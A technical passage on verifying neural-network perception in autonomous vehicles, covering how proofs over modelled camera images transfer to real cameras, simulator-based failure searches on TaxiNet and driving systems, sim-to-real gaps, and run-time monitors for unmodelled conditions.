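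The choice of layer limits which conditions the method can express. The last layers of a steering network retain mainly the information needed for steering, so a classifier may be unable to use them to detect a car in the next lane. Earlier layers contain more information about such details, but using them requires the verifier to analyse a larger part of the network.

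## How far a result about modelled images carries over to a real camera

Ma and colleagues stated that a proof over generated images also covers a real camera when every real image lies close to a generated one. A weaker condition is enough, because an image affects the vehicle only through the action it causes.

### From a difference in actions to a difference in paths

Suppose that for every state $s$ the system can reach, and for all surroundings $e$, some modelled image causes nearly the same action as the real one:

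$$|C(P(s,e)) - C(G(s,z))| \le d \quad \text{for some permitted } z.$$

The real action then equals a modelled action plus an error $w$ of at most $d$. Every step of the real system is therefore also a step of the disturbed model

$$s' = f\big(s,\; C(G(s,z)) + w\big), \qquad |w| \le d.$$

If a verifier proves this model safe for every such $w$, the real system is also safe, provided that $f$ describes the vehicle correctly. The verifier must widen the range of actions by $d$ on each side before it applies the dynamics. It must also let the latent variables change at every step, since a different $z$ may match the real image each time.

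Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, make the general point that a guarantee about a model carries over to a real system if an assumption linking the two is true. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, and found that those about sensing and perception are often underspecified. A limit on $d$ is at least specific enough to test.

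Even if a proof does not include $w$, we can still bound how far the real path strays from the modelled one. Keep the surroundings and latent variables fixed. Let $a(s)$ be the action that the real image causes and $m(s)$ the one that the modelled image causes. The real system is in state $s$, the model is in state $\hat s$, and in this derivation $e$ stands for the distance between them, not for the surroundings. After one step, that distance is at most

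$$|f(s, a(s)) - f(s, m(s))| + |f(s, m(s)) - f(\hat s, m(\hat s))|.$$

The first term compares two actions from the same state. It is at most $b\,d$, where $b$ is the most that the next state can change per unit of change in the action. The second compares two runs of the model and is at most $L\,e$, where $L$ is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between them. In the worst case, then,

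$$e' = L\,e + b\,d, \qquad \text{and from } e_0 = 0: \quad e_t = b\,d\,\frac{L^t - 1}{L - 1}.$$

With $b\,d = 0.01$ and $L = 0.9$, the gap never reaches 0.1, however long the run. If $L = 1.05$ instead, the gap can grow to about 26 after 100 steps. A camera model that is accurate enough for one controller may therefore be too inaccurate to be useful for another.

The taxiing controller tolerates steering errors well if its estimates are perfect. Near the centreline, each step shrinks the distance between two runs to about 79% of its previous value, if offset and heading are suitably weighted in that distance. A constant steering error of 1 degree moves the aircraft's path sideways by $1/0.74 \approx 1.35$ m, and an error of 7.4 degrees would move it to the runway's edge. But with a real perception network, $L$ also depends on how sharply the network's estimates change between neighbouring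 states, which can make $L$ much larger.

### Why nobody can prove the value of $d$

An engineer can easily estimate $d$ from samples by taking a photograph from a known state, generating the modelled image for the same state, and comparing the controller's actions on the two images. The largest difference in the sample is a lower limit on $d$, since another photograph may produce a larger one. To prove an upper limit, a verifier would have to bound the controller's action over all real images. That would require the camera formula that the model was built to replace. Conformal prediction can give a limit that holds for most runs, but not all.

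An average pixel error is a poor indicator of $d$. In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) point out that a model may put a disturbance in the pixel next to the correct one, which makes the pixel error large even though the system may behave the same way. They recommend comparing the resulting state estimates, control actions or numbers of unsafe events instead.

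Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found a spot on the simulated runway where the taxiing network mistakes a painted strip at the side for the centreline and steers the aircraft off the runway. When they covered the strip with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same starting point. A camera model that leaves out the strip would therefore miss this failure.

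The average error might not reveal the omission. If the strip fills 0.5% of the picture and the model gets those pixels wrong by half the brightness scale and every other pixel right, the root mean square error is about 0.035. The taxiing generators have errors between 0.032 and 0.041, so an error of this size would not stand out.

Averages of action errors have a similar weakness. If a controller's action is exactly right for 999 images and off by 20 degrees for one, the average error is only 0.02 degrees, but $d$ is at least 20.

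### Searching for failures in a simulator

Flight and driving simulators draw shadows, clouds and other traffic that the smaller camera models leave out. Verifiers can't analyse programs as large as these simulators, but engineers can run the complete system in a simulator and search for failures. Any failure they find may reveal a condition that a proof should have covered, although a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none.

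An early method limits the search to images that can affect whether the system fails. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, studied a simulated car with an emergency brake. Radar measures distances up to 30 m, and beyond that an image classifier has to recognise a car ahead. They simulated the brake once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. The classifier can change the outcome only from starting states where the car stops in the first simulation and crashes in the second.

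For these states, they generated road pictures that differ in brightness and in the position of the car ahead. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, failed to detect a car in the middle of the road when the picture was dark. At 25 mph and a distance of 40 m, this mistake led to a crash. At 28 mph and 50 m, the following car still stopped in time. In a second simulator, a network had to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified pictures that the search found led to a collision with the cow.

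Three years later, researchers from Boeing and the University of California tested Boeing's TaxiNet with the VerifAI toolkit (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*). A Scenic program chose the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position at random, and X-Plane simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. The aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline. It had to get within 1.5 m of it in 10 seconds and then stay there.

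TaxiNet met this requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true position in the failed cases, the aircraft always met the requirement, so the network caused all the failures. Some happened in dim early-morning light, and others where a second runway crosses the first and interrupts the markings. The network also performed erratically on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

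They then retrained the network on the same number of images, drawn from a wider range of conditions:

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network was better at the crossing but worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the second network further on extra images from the crossing alone, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. They say a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy. These results are from 2020 and cover one network, so they do not show what newer networks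 achieve.

Random runs show how often a system fails but give only a rough picture of where. Chakraborty and Bansal instead map all the starting states that lead to a failure. They divided the offset, the heading and the position along a 150 m stretch of runway into 101 values each, which gives about a million states. For each state, they rendered one X-Plane image and stored the resulting action. A numerical method then works backwards from the runway's edge and approximates

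$$V(s) = \min_t \,(10 - |p_t|),$$

the smallest distance to the edge in a run that starts in $s$. If $V(s) \le 0$, the aircraft leaves the runway.

Repeating the calculation with perfect estimates separated the failures caused by the network's mistakes from those that no estimate could prevent. The network added failures mainly near the edges, where the camera sees less of the runway. The failure region was larger on the right because the camera is on the right wing and has a narrower view of the runway from that side. Darkness made some starting positions unsafe by hiding the centreline, but it also hid the painted strip and so removed the failure the strip had caused.

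The calculation took 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state would take 67.5 days, at 6 seconds per run. A random search for a single failure is much faster. It found the painted-strip failure after 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes. The map is not a proof, because the method interpolates between grid states and can miss a failure region between them.

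For an indoor robot with five state variables, the same method needed 24 million images and took six and a half days. It found that the robot drove into a glass door and tried to pass through gaps too narrow for it.

Another way to choose tests is to list situations systematically. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, use a simplified model of highway traffic. For each combination of manoeuvres, they run a model checker to try to prove that the combination can't occur. If it can, the model checker returns an example, which their program turns into a test in CARLA. A monitor checks whether the car stayed safe and whether the intended situation occurred. A crash in some other situation is still a failure, but it also suggests that the traffic model is too imprecise.

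### Simulators and models compared with hardware

A simulator's pictures and physics may differ from the real ones, so a failure in the simulator might not occur on a road. Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a car that turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates. They built a digital copy of a test track in California from laser scans and photographs, and ran 1,294 simulations with the driving software Apollo. In 2% of the simulations, the car's centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

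Seven of the simulated cases were repeated on the real track, with a dummy on a motorised platform. Two had been unsafe in simulation and five had been safe, three of them only narrowly. The real car was unsafe in 5 of 8 runs of the unsafe cases, including one collision, and safe in 14 of 15 runs of the others. With so few runs, even if they were independent, a rate of unsafe runs as high as 28% in the cases that were safe in simulation would still be consistent with the data at 95% confidence. Collecting more data is laborious, because eight people needed a day to set up the equipment and carry out about 25 runs.

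The simulation and the track tests agreed less well on distances than on verdicts. In one case, the smallest distance was 4.8 m in simulation and between 3.4 and 14.4 m on the track. For four runs, Fremont and colleagues also calculated the Skorokhod distance, the largest deviation between two paths in space or time. Shifting a path by 1 m or 1 second gives a distance of 1. The real paths were 5 to 11 units from the simulated ones, so a simulated margin of a few metres could disappear on the track. They conclude that the simulator is not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

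This experiment provides little evidence about cameras, because Apollo detected obstacles with a laser scanner and the researchers attribute only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. They trace four to the planning software and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Some of the deviation also came from the test equipment, since someone had to start the dummy by hand.

A small racing car provides the clearest example of a proof that did not carry over. Waite and colleagues describe earlier work in which their co-author Radoslav Ivanov and others proved several controllers safe on a simulated track. The real car crashed repeatedly when it used them. Metal surfaces reflected some of the laser scanner's beams away, so the wall appeared to have gaps. When the researchers covered these surfaces, the number of crashes fell significantly.

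Waite and colleagues therefore add a second model, trained on real scans, to the ideal model of the scanner. They train a classifier to predict which beams will be lost, then set those beams to the scanner's maximum range, because a single generator would also produce every value between a normal distance and a missing reflection. With this model, they prove that the car drives safely if another network first cleans up the scans.

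The same approach could represent glare by setting the affected pixels to white, but Waite and colleagues did not test it on real pictures. Their camera experiments use synthetic blur and contrast changes in the MountainCar task.

Recent drone experiments separate errors in the images from errors in the physics. In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a real quadrotor flies in a hall where tracking cameras measure its position, while a simulator draws what the drone would see in a virtual scene. *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (2026) describes a similar test with a real gate, tilted by 45 to 80 degrees. A program uses the measured positions to compute a black-and-white image of the gate, which it sends to the drone's controller. Both tests replace $f$ with the real dynamics, but the images still come from a model, so these flights can't measure $d$.

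A test with real pictures has to include the camera. In *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a controller trained only in simulation flew a real quadrotor through gaps in several environments, including gaps with shapes that were not in its training. This is evidence that simulated pictures can be good enough for training, but successful flights do not bound the error in other places.

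*VISION-SLS* (2026) comes closer to the transfer condition, though its quadrotor is simulated. Its controller computes a tube around the planned path that allows for perception error and uncertain dynamics, and keeps the whole tube away from obstacles. The controller violated no limits in any trial, while a version without these safety margins succeeded in only 29.47% of trials. For a real drone, the result would depend on whether the perception error stays within the range the controller assumes.

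### Recognising unmodelled conditions during operation

If a proof covers only some conditions, operators can restrict the system to those, but they first need to know which conditions are safe. Mitra and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a wide range of conditions and fits a perception contract to it. If the network does not satisfy the contract, or the contract does not keep the system safe, the procedure shrinks the range and repeats. Researchers have used it to find ranges of ambient light and sun angle that are safe for automated landing. Such ranges define an operational design domain in quantities that an operator can measure.

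A new location may still differ from the tested one in ways that nobody listed. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) calculate how likely an existing model is to fit the new location. Like Cleaveland and colleagues, they use intervals of error probabilities to calculate the lowest probability that the system stays safe. They then collect labelled data at the new location and use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the true error rates there are to lie within the intervals.

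Suppose the model allows an error rate between 2 and 6%, and all rates are equally likely in advance. If the network makes 2 errors in 50 images at the new location, the probability that the true rate lies in that range is only about 52%. With 20 errors in 500 images, it is about 97%. In the second case, we can say with about 97% confidence that the system's probability of being safe is at least the calculated value. Peper and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and it can't detect changes that happen after the data are collected.

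The system needs a run-time monitor to detect such changes. This is a program that raises an alarm when the assumptions of the proof appear to be violated. The monitor cannot check a perception contract directly, because the contract refers to the true state and only the estimate is known during operation. Suppose the aircraft is 6 m from the centreline and the network estimates 0.2 m. That estimate would be acceptable for an aircraft near the centreline, and the monitor has no independent way to detect that the aircraft is elsewhere.

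One remedy is to reverse the contract. For an estimate $z$, the set

$$M^{-1}(z) = \{\, s : z \in M(s) \,\}$$

contains every state in which the contract permits that estimate, and the system can choose an action that is safe for all of them. This allows for errors within the contract. But if an unmodelled condition makes the network violate the contract, the true state may be missing from the set.

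A monitor can also check the sequence of estimates alone, as Păsăreanu and her co-authors do to avoid needing the true state. At 5 m/s and a heading of 10 degrees, the taxiing aircraft moves less than 0.9 m sideways in a second, so a 4 m jump between two estimates within that second must be an error. The check would miss the error if the network consistently mistook a painted strip for the centreline, because the estimates would change as smoothly as correct ones.

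Other monitors use whatever else the system can observe. Mitra and colleagues describe an algorithm that takes a Scenic program describing the design domain and learns to predict from observable quantities whether the system is about to leave that domain. These quantities can include time of day and rainfall, but the exact positions of other vehicles may not be available. The monitor will not raise an alarm for a condition that is neither in the program nor reflected in the observed quantities.

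*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) trains a classifier on known failures of the taxiing system. When the classifier detects a similar situation, a backup controller takes over. Because it detects failures of the whole control loop rather than errors in an estimate, it can ignore harmless errors. But it is not guaranteed to detect kinds of failure that the search for failures missed.

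The alarm also has to come early enough for the backup controller to act. If an aircraft is 9.5 m from the centreline with its nose pointing outwards by 6 degrees, it will move another 0.52 m sideways in the next second whatever the controller does, so an alarm at that point is too late.
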